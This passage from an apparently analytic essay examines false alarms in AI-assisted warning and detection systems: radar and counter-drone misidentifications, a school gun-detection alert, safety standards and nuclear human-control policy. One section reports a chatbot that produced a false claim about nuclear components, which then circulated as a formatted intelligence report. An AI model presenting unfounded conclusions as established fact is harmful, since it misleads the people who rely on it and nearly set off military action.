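| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 32 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes |

Petrov decided in less than five minutes, so a crew watching for missiles could perhaps judge 20 flagged cases an hour. In laboratory tests, a detector is usually set so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs. At that rate, the crew could handle the false flags from a system that processes 400 inputs an hour. Each rotating radar on the DEW Line made 72,000 automatic decisions an hour, which would produce 3,600 false flags.

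Even 20 an hour is optimistic, because harmless inputs such as geese or glints often come in groups. A crew that copes easily on an average night may be overwhelmed when many arrive at once.

### When almost every case is harmless

If one flagged case in 10,000 is a real threat, a crew that handles 20 cases an hour will see a real threat once every 500 hours on average. An operator who dismissed every flagged case would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

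Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, making up roughly a tenth of cases or fewer. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Much of the Same* that this prevalence effect appears in newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening, so training doesn't remove it.

In their own experiment, Pesenti and colleagues found a different pattern, with people doing worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. They showed 226 people 150 galaxies each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. People correctly identified 72 per cent of smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves and switch wrongly, as students do when a multiple-choice test has too many Bs in a row.

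In a warning crew, the prevalence effect would cause missed attacks, while the effect in the galaxy experiment would cause more false alarms. The participants in that experiment didn't know the true mix and received no feedback. A new crew may start out in a similar position, but after a few months it will know that almost everything is harmless. The prevalence effect is then the greater danger, and it fits well with the behavior of the DEW Line observers who cancelled alarms without looking at the screen.

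Learned deferral only slightly raises the share of real threats among the cases people must judge. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays in which about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred one image in ten, they deferred 38 to 48 per cent of the images that showed a collapsed lung. At the 48 per cent rate, a similar system for threats would make them nearly five times as common among deferred cases as among all cases, raising their share from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,100.

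Supervisors could add simulated threats to keep operators alert, but simulated data on live displays caused the alarm of November 1979.

### A false intelligence report in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that an AI chatbot had helped produce. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. Schuler (2026) summarises their account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

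An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

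The chatbot's output about nuclear components was false, but the published accounts don't explain whether it invented the components or misread a document. In the alarms over the moon and sunlit clouds, by contrast, sensors had detected real but harmless objects that looked like weapons.

The case is still useful evidence about human checks. The check that worked went back to the raw material, much as officers in June 1980 compared the false missile counts with direct data from the sensors. Anyone who read only the finished report had little reason to doubt it, because the second use of AI had formatted it like ordinary intelligence work. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong; a reader who doesn't know it is wrong has even less protection.

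The check also came late, when aircraft were already in the air. People hear about such errors mainly when somebody catches them, so one success is weak evidence of how many reports pass unexamined.

### Volunteers and trained crews

Of the people tested in these experiments, the cadets are the most like a warning crew, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The civilian results may therefore exaggerate how easily a machine's wrong advice misleads a competent officer. The effects of rare targets are a safer guide to what crews will do, because they also appear in trained screeners.

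Real crews can telephone another site, check a second sensor or look for a launch notice, none of which the experiments allowed. They also face pressures that no online survey can reproduce. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

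The classification experiments also offered people only two answers (animal or no animal, friend or enemy, smooth or not smooth), and nobody had to judge an object that fitted neither. A better test would hide a few such objects among thousands of ordinary cases, let trained operators ask for more information, and count how often they realised that neither label applied.

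## AI detectors in use: balloons, birds and a bag of crisps

In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at an object they thought was a drug cartel's drone. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), the object now appears to have been a party balloon made of mylar, a shiny, metal-coated plastic film.

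The Pentagon had lent the laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a military task force trained the CBP staff who used it, although its soldiers had no authority to shoot down drones in the area. An official told the defence news site TWZ that nobody had fired a laser weapon at drones in the continental United States before.

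CBP fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport, without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). The FAA was already worried about airliners, because a laser beam that misses its target keeps going. Late on 10 February it ordered the airspace within 10 miles of the city closed for ten days, but reopened it after about eight hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

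### What is known about the balloon

In Fox News's *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion*, a US official said the military first assessed the object as a possible foreign drone and later determined that it was a party balloon. None of these reports names the sensor that detected it, mentions software that classified it, or explains how the military later identified it. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work* identifies the laser as a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment, but a separate radar or a person with binoculars could have picked the target, so the available evidence doesn't justify counting El Paso as an AI failure.

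The balloon is probably the right explanation, since several news organisations heard about it from their own sources, but it is not certain. The administration publicly insisted that cartel drones had entered US airspace, but offered no evidence. The officials who described a balloon did so anonymously, and ABC's sources knew only that it wasn't a weather balloon. *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public, states that the laser did not hit a target at all.

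"Drone" was a reasonable first guess, because a Homeland Security official had told Congress that detectors pick up about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the southern border. But that figure comes from the same kind of equipment whose reliability is in question, so it includes any balloons the detectors registered as drones.

Two weeks later the military shot down another object with a laser. This one was a drone, but it belonged to CBP. In a joint statement, the agencies called it "seemingly threatening". A perfect drone classifier would not have helped, because the crew needed to know who owned the aircraft, much as Russian officers in 1995 needed the notice about the Norwegian rocket.

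### "No risks" over Israel

On 10 October 2026 Israel's air force tracked an unidentified object that had entered Israeli airspace and directed ground forces towards it. i24NEWS's *IDF says mysterious object that entered Israeli airspace over the weekend* (2026) reports that the military concluded it was probably a balloon or some other device lifted by hot air. The military also said it could confirm that the object was not a drone, which is a stronger claim and an odd one, since nobody had found the object on the ground. A track that drifted with the wind might justify the claim, but the statement didn't mention one. A balloon isn't necessarily harmless either, and the military said only that the object may have been innocuous.

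In the same statement, the military responded to a rise in reports of false alarms and interceptions. It said that drones and birds are very hard to tell apart, so it takes no risks and moves quickly to intercept once it identifies a threat. This implies that some interceptors have gone after birds, but the military gave no number.

"No risks" can only refer to the risk of missing an attack. Chow's rule becomes simpler if a crew has no time to defer and must either fire or hold. With $p$, $M$ and $F$ as before (the chance of an attack and the costs of a miss and a false alarm), firing is cheaper when

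$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a drone is 100 times as bad as wasting a shot, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. That includes objects with a 2 per cent chance, of which 49 in every 50 would be harmless. Crews that repeatedly shoot at birds may therefore be following the policy with equipment that is no worse than before.

$F$ is never zero, though, and it depends on the location. Debris falls, laser beams continue past the target, and a regulator may shut a city's airport. A blurred radar track that could justify a shot over a war zone could be a poor reason to fire beside El Paso's runways.

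### Sending an aircraft to look

On 6 September 2026 the Polish military detected an unidentified object coming from the direction of Belarus and sent up a helicopter. Flights from Rzeszów-Jasionka airport stopped briefly to make room for it. The object was a flock of birds, according to *Mistænkt krænkelse af polsk luftrum viste sig at være fugle* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T. that cites Reuters.

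A week later, Lithuania closed Vilnius airport and NATO summoned at least one fighter, according to Sytas's Reuters report *Lithuania says drone sighting turns out to be flock of birds* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026) reports that the authorities announced a possible air threat at about 12.59 p.m. and lifted the alert at 1.37 p.m., after the pilots had found birds. Lithuania's crisis centre explained that birds and unmanned aircraft can have similar signatures in the first radar data.

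Both alarms came during the autumn migration, the season when waterfowl used to swamp the Mid-Canada Line. Neither report mentions AI.

Deferral handled these false alarms fairly well. The radar operators could not tell what they had detected, so a pilot went to look, and eyesight works very differently from radar. The check has to be fast because Vilnius is only about 30 km from Belarus, a distance that a drone flying at 150 km an hour would cover in 12 minutes. A fighter pilot can identify the object and, if necessary, presumably shoot it down on the same flight.

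### Telling a bird from a drone

Counter-drone systems can draw on several clues, and no single one is enough. In general terms they are:

| Clue | Small drone | Bird | Party balloon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving parts on radar | Fast rotors | Slow wingbeats, or none in a glide | None |
| Movement through the air | Flies under power, can hover | Flies, glides or circles | Drifts with the wind |
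| Radio transmissions | Usually a control or video link | None | None |
| Heat | Warm motors and battery | Warm body | Close to air temperature |

Each clue has gaps. A drone on a preset route may transmit nothing, for example, and a gliding bird shows no wingbeats.

The radar clue from the rotors also arrives late. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so if the rotors reflect 100 times less than the drone's body, a radar can detect them at only $100^{-1/4}$, or about 32 per cent, of the range at which it detects the body. A radar that first detects the drone at 6 km would not pick up the rotors until the drone came within 1.9 km, nearly three and a half minutes later at 20 metres a second. Until then, the radar data would show little more than a small moving object, which fits the Lithuanian centre's remark about first radar data.

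Balloons should be easier, because a program can subtract the wind from the object's motion. If an object moves east at 8 metres a second in a wind blowing east at 7, its airspeed is only 1 metre a second and it is probably drifting. A drone hovering in the same wind has an airspeed of 7 metres a second. The test fails on a calm day, when a hovering drone and a balloon both stay still. Echo strength doesn't help either, because a foil balloon 40 cm across, treated as a metal sphere, has a radar cross-section of $\pi \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.13$ square metres, more than many small drones have.

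Some drone radars began as instruments for watching birds. The Dutch company Robin Radar tracked birds around airports and wind farms before it turned to drones. Starting with birds is sensible because makers of bird radars have to track small, slow objects and learn how they fly. Air defence radars have traditionally filtered out such objects as clutter, as the DEW Line's designers tried to do with geese. Bird radar makers therefore have recordings of birds as well as drones, though these are less useful for identifying balloons and kites.

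It is much harder to establish how often these systems raise false alarms in use. Laboratory scores are a poor substitute because they mostly come from known drones or simulated flight paths. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, writes that even the number of drone incursions at American sites is largely classified or unresolved.

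### The price of a "bird" label

Software that can recognise birds can stop reporting them, but it will then also stop reporting any drone it mistakes for a bird.

Suppose that a radar detects 20,000 birds and 20 hostile drones in a season. The software correctly labels 99 per cent of the birds and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the drones as birds. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Alarms from birds | Alarms from drones | Drones ignored | Share of alarms that are drones |
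| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No "bird" label | 20,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.1% |
| With a "bird" label | 200 | 19 | 1 | 8.7% |

This will often be a good trade-off, because a crew that has to judge 20,020 alarms by itself would probably miss more than one drone. But when the software removes a drone from the screen, nobody has a reason to look for it, whereas a tired operator who dismisses a drone might look again a minute later.

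The 5 per cent are the drones that look most like birds to that system, not a random sample. An opponent might adapt its drones to the filter, so the miss rate measured this year could be too low for next year.

A less drastic design keeps the track on the screen at low priority and classifies the object again as it comes closer and the data improve. The software could also require stronger evidence before labelling an object near a sensitive site as a bird. Both choices reduce the time the software saves the crew.

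A detector with a "bird" label also has a closed list, so it still has to classify a balloon as a drone or a bird. The categories can also be too narrow at a later stage. According to Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations sells analysis software to the US Air Force, one command wants each drone sorted as "careless, clueless, or criminal". All three categories are for drones. The sensors may have filtered out the birds by then, but if they haven't, the analysts have no category for them.

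### The school camera in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searched images from the school's cameras for guns, flagged one of the teenagers, Taki Allen. Police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only a bag of Doritos.

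Here, unlike in El Paso, AI certainly made the first identification, but it is less clear what it reacted to. In The Banner's later report, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded instead that the alert was set off by the position and angle of Allen's hand, along with an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If the Inspector General is right, training the system on thousands of crisp packets would help little, because a phone held at the same angle might set it off too. Even developers find it difficult to work out which part of an image their network responded to, so either explanation could be wrong.

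The software was not supposed to summon the police by itself. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff in a central office review every alert and either validate it, which means calling the police, or cancel it. In effect the system defers every case. Principals and other staff receive the messages only for information. The school system's timeline is:

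- **7.04 p.m.** Omnilert issues the alert.
- **7.05 to 7.06 p.m.** The director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the image and cancel the alert.
- **7.17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. As it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- **7.23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

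The central review worked and took two minutes, but an earlier human check may have failed. The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that the software gave the bag a confidence of 90 per cent and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded it. No court has tested these claims.

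The principal at first missed the correction because it was sent separately from the picture. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general's investigators observed that anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the second text, which cancelled the alert. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds.

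The students' lawyers allege in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, which the officer forwarded. A screenshot does not update when reviewers cancel the alert. A police facilitator had helped cancel this one 11 minutes before the principal called, so someone working with the department knew about the cancellation, but the people sending the cars did not. Body camera footage described in WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows officers doubting the alert after they had arrived at the school.

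The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone has the same view, and training staff twice a year. The school system has concentrated on retraining and reminders. It told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. Training may help, but the principal saw an alarming picture with no cancellation on it, and other people could easily make the same mistake. The Lawyers' Committee proposes a stronger remedy, recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and making dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. That would work even when somebody forwards an old screenshot.

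In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, Eberhart (2026) interviewed the law professor Michele Gilman. She says the students will have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm, but that later mistakes by officials don't necessarily erase the company's own negligence.

### Counting the dismissals

Unlike the balloon and bird cases, the school case has a rough count of dismissed alerts. According to the inspector general, the county's schools have had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police.

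If "thousands" means 5,000 alerts in two years, staff across the county dealt with about seven alerts a day. The system uses about 9,500 cameras, so each camera produced an alert about once every four years. That figure makes the system look better than the 99 per cent figure does, though they would both be accurate.

The 99 per cent could include correct alerts that needed no response, such as one about an on-duty police officer's gun, so it isn't exactly a false alarm rate. Still, it makes the alleged 90 per cent confidence hard to read as a 90 per cent chance of a gun. If typical alerts had similar scores and those scores were accurate probabilities, nine alerts in ten would have involved guns.

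Totals also don't show whether the errors fall equally on everyone. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule that out, because a system can make more mistakes about one group without any data on who belongs to it. Testing this would require counting false alerts by group. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in schools, but published versions will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, according to the interim report by its school safety centre (MCSS, 2025).

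Even the total counts for military systems are poor. Siskind told Vincent that the head of US Northern Command had put drone incursions at one or two a day across military installations, but could not say whether incursions were increasing or more systems were detecting them. She also described troops logging sightings in spreadsheets and analysts taking two months to return a slide presentation. She sells a replacement for these methods, so she has an interest in making them sound inadequate.

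An incident report can show that a failure is possible and sometimes where in the chain it happened, and the school timeline shows both clearly. But without a count of correct dismissals, a report can't show how often the failure happens. The news from Vilnius would have been the same whether Lithuania's radars had correctly dismissed 99 other flocks that month, a failure rate of 1 per cent, or 99,999, a rate of 0.001 per cent.

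Incident reports also capture false alarms more reliably than missed threats. A flock that closes an airport makes the news at once, but a drone that the software labels a bird goes unreported unless it does damage. An air force that responds to embarrassing headlines by dismissing more objects will therefore appear to have improved, even if it has started to miss drones.

Reported successes need the same caution. In September 2026, military officials told CBS News that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that the number of drones probing the border had fallen by three-quarters (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). The laser may well have deterred the cartels, but the number of drones detected would also fall if operators became stricter about what they recorded as a drone. The count of drones brought down also leaves out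 any harmless objects that the crews fired at or let pass.

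## What safety standards and military rules require

Makers of automated cars have the same problem as radar designers, since no list covers everything that can happen on a road. Their written standard for dealing with it is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. It covers harm that a vehicle causes while all its parts are working, whereas an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. For example, a camera program can mistake a low sun for a red light without any part having failed. The term in ISO 21448 for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency", which includes an incomplete specification.

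Military rules mostly take a different approach and require a person to make or supervise the decision.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to danger. The standard covers only road vehicles, but its four areas fit warning radars well:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | A satellite that the computer finds in its catalogue | Geese near the DEW Line's towers |
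| Unknown | Anything nobody considered that the radar happens to ignore | The moon at Thule before 5 October 1960 |

The engineers' job is to shrink the right-hand column. They look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous response, test the ones they find, then improve the design, restrict what the system does or give control back to the driver. They search for unknown conditions through long trials on real roads and randomised simulations. The moon became a known hazard when it set off the alarm, and a known safe input after RCA fitted the Moon Gater.

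Nobody expects the unknown unsafe area to become empty. The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small, and statistics limit how strong that argument can be. If dangerous surprises arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a day, the chance of seeing none in $n$ days is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ quiet days:

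$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Five days without a false alarm at Thule would have shown only that false alarms came less often than once every 40 hours. To claim fewer than one every ten years, the Air Force would have needed about 30 years without a false alarm, or ten years at three sites. A fleet of 100,000 cars accumulates 30 years of driving in under three hours. Trial and error in real use is therefore a much better safeguard for cars than for missile warning.

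ISO 21448 places duties mainly on the manufacturer. In principle, a car that never recognises when a situation is unfamiliar could still comply if the evidence showed that dangerous unfamiliar situations were rare enough.

### Design domains and safety cases

Engineers can also reduce unexpected inputs by limiting where a system may operate. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI systems in general need an operational design domain, because without one there are too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks.

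Khlaaf also warns against assuming that a system is safe because it meets its requirements. In one of her examples, a car must get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Similarly, a warning radar could be required to report every launch within a minute, and a safety requirement could forbid it to present an object as a missile if its speed doesn't fit a missile's path. Thule's radar might have met the first requirement but failed the second.

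A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues point out that its guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside the design domain, and they see out-of-distribution detection as a way to find out when the system has left it. They draw the world as a large region $W$ that contains the design domain $C$. Inside $C$ lies $M$, the part that the trained model covers adequately, and inside $M$ are patches $B$ where the model is wrong anyway. For an imaginary warning radar with a learned classifier, the regions might contain:

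- **Outside $C$:** echoes from a type of spacecraft that the designers never undertook to handle.
- **Inside $C$ but outside $M$:** the aurora, which the specification lists but which appears in only a few recordings from one winter.
- **Inside $B$:** satellite fragments, which appear in thousands of recordings but which the model still labels as missiles, because its training settings favoured catching every missile.

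A detector that measures distance from the training data has a fair chance of flagging the aurora. It will probably miss the fragments, because they resemble the training data. To catch those, engineers could train a separate detector to predict the classifier's mistakes. Hodge and colleagues note that a separate detector provides an independent check, while one built into the classifier is more efficient but closely tied to the classifier's performance.

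The moon is harder to place on this map. If the design domain is a list of objects, the moon lies outside it. If it is a list of conditions, such as a site in Greenland, a season and a range of elevation angles, the radar met all of them when the moon rose. An assessor could then accept a safety case for the whole of $C$ even though nobody had considered the moon. Cars have this problem too, but a car often leaves its domain in a way that a simple monitor can detect, such as by driving into snow, whereas a fixed radar stays in place and receives unexpected inputs through its antenna.

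Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector at the start, such as a false positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". A warning radar, for example, might have to flag 90 per cent of objects from classes withheld from training, with no more than 20 false flags an hour, about as many as a two-person crew could examine. The 90 per cent would apply only to the classes in the test, but an assessor could check whether the detector met it. The limit on false flags would rule out many detectors that do well in laboratory comparisons.

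They also want the system to keep logging evidence that contradicts its safety case. On that view, the October 1960 alarm would have invalidated any safety case for Thule until someone revised the case.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A replacement was due by 3 September 2026, so some of the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. In late July, Just Security, an online forum on national security law, described the replacement as pending.

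The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore seems to exclude a satellite or radar that only reports what it detects, however much AI it uses, but it covers a counter-drone gun that picks its own targets. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it's doubtful that it governed the border officers who fired the borrowed laser near El Paso.

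*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. That definition of a weapon system would cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, but it might still exclude a missile warning network that selects no targets.

For weapons that the directive does cover, these are the duties closest to the problem of unfamiliar inputs:

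| Subject | Wording | Who or what must notice the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of force | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A person |
| Limits on an engagement | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" | The system |
| Monitoring | "identify and address changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" | Unspecified |
| AI principles | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Unspecified |
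| Testing | "robust according to design requirements" | Testers, before use |

The duty on engagements comes closest to requiring a machine to defer. It applies when a system can't complete an engagement within the time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that its commander intended. A program can check the time and location, but neither check would stop it from engaging a party balloon that drifts through the right area at the right time. A strict reading would cover this case too, since no commander intends to shoot at a balloon, but a system can comply only if it can tell that the object isn't a drone.

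The monitoring duty explicitly mentions data inputs, which is promising, but a team that reviews recordings once a month could satisfy it. It also belongs to a senior review that many weapons don't need. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden attacks, a category that would cover many counter-drone systems, for which birds and balloons are a daily problem. (Those weapons still need testing, and the services must still watch for changes in the environment that call for more of it.)

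The testing duty has the weakness that Smith described. If the design requirements omit the moon, a test against them will omit it too. A provision that is more useful here requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new input data, which should speed up repairs after the first unexpected input.

The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and an attack on a harmless object would count as an unintended engagement. The directive calls on the services to reduce such engagements to acceptable levels, and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

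Even the requirement for human judgement is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate level" of judgement or specify who decides it, and that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before that revision that the directive had never required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 text doesn't use the phrase either.

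### Human control of nuclear decisions

The phrase does appear in nuclear policy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters for early warning because a warning would inform that decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year.

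Congress stated as policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement between two rivals was valuable, but the statement has no means of verification and does not cover the warning that might prompt that decision.

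All of these commitments guard against a machine that launches by itself, and none requires a warning system to recognise an unfamiliar input. Petrov's centre and NORAD in 1960 would both have met a human-in-the-loop rule because people made the decisions, but the machines gave those people a wrong report with the highest rating. A stricter rule for "informing" would have to specify what information the person receives, as well as require a person to be present.

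### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with AI. It ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Unlike the directive, the memorandum applies to warning systems, because it covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt.

The memorandum requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is the only one of these rules that directly addresses operation outside the design, but it requires the system to perform there, not to recognise that conditions have changed. A classifier that abstains on strange echoes might meet the definition, as might one that keeps labelling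 them and is usually right. The memorandum's definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, but doesn't specify whether people or software should do the monitoring.

The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may mention them.

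A week later, Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Testing before use can find some inputs that the designers never listed, but shorter trials give weaker evidence. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so halving the number of trials doubles that bound.

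Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

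That repository would help with the shortage of counts, especially if it also recorded how many objects the systems had dismissed correctly. But the draft still has the same gap as the older rules. It requires adequate monitoring data for the people in control but doesn't require a system to recognise an input outside its design. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

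Better-worded rules will achieve little if the services don't follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The watchdog's survey included weapons for target recognition.

### Two views of AI in early warning

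General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could help process the growing volume of data and improve decisions, as long as people made them. The history of false alarms supports this position well. In most of the famous cases, evidence against an attack existed outside the sensor that raised the alarm. Astronomers could have supplied the time of moonrise at Thule, and Norway had announced its rocket. A program could check the position of the sun, the catalogue of satellites, every launch notice and every other sensor within seconds, while Petrov had less than five minutes and a display he distrusted. Cutting the check from ten minutes to one would give leaders nine more minutes to think.

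(Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which proposed an automated response system for attacks that leave leaders too little time. Cotton's condition rules that out.)

The strategy scholar James Johnson, in *AI and the Bomb* (2023), and Alice Saltini, in a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, warn of the dangers of learned systems. In support of their view, a learned system would depend on simulated attacks and may be most confident about a harmless input that nobody simulated. It also may not give leaders more time, because planners who know that an assessment takes one minute can set an earlier deadline for a decision. A fast and confident report also gives people less reason to wait for the radars.

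Combining sensors doesn't necessarily cure the overconfidence. Take the invented numbers used earlier for a closed list of causes, in which a satellite signal meant either an attack or electrical noise. The radar confirms a real attack nine times in ten and gives a false confirmation one time in 1,000. Now suppose the radar has had time to look and has found nothing. A program that combines both sensors computes the odds of an attack as

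$$\frac{10^{-5} \times 0.5}{10^{-9}} \times \frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 500$$

which is a probability of 99.8 per cent. The radar's silence hardly matters, because the program considers a satellite error almost impossible. With the unlisted reflection included, the odds are

$$\frac{10^{-5} \times 0.5}{10^{-9} + 10^{-4}} \times \frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 0.005$$

or a probability of about 0.5 per cent. Officers with two separate displays would see at once that the sensors disagreed, but officers who received only the combined figure would not. Dual phenomenology protects them only if the disagreement reaches them.

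Both sides want people to make the final decision, so the strength of each case depends largely on what the AI would send them. Cotton's case is strongest for a system that searches for harmless explanations and presents the evidence, while the critics' case is strongest against one that sends a single probability of attack. A system that is good at finding harmless explanations will sometimes find one for a real attack, so it should add its explanation to the warning without cancelling it.

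### When neither silence nor alarm is safe

An automated car that can't handle a situation may pull over and stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. For many weapons, the equivalent is to hold fire. A warning system has no such safe state. If it stays silent, its users will assume there is no attack, and if it raises the alarm, bombers may take off or leaders may consider a launch. Shutting down is even worse, because it leaves the rest of the sky unwatched. Any fallback should therefore apply only to the strange signal, while the system continues to process the others.

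How bad each mistake would be also depends on a country's forces. A country with missile submarines safely at sea could still retaliate after a missed warning, so a failure to warn would be less harmful to it than to a country whose weapons are all at known bases.

Lowering the stated confidence is the easiest fallback to build because the message format stays the same, but no principle determines how far to lower it. If a crew treats anything above 80 per cent as a threat, lowering the figure from 99.98 per cent to 85 will not change their response. Lowering it to 60 will make them defer, but they will still read the figure as a probable attack, and they won't know whether the evidence was evenly balanced or the object was strange.

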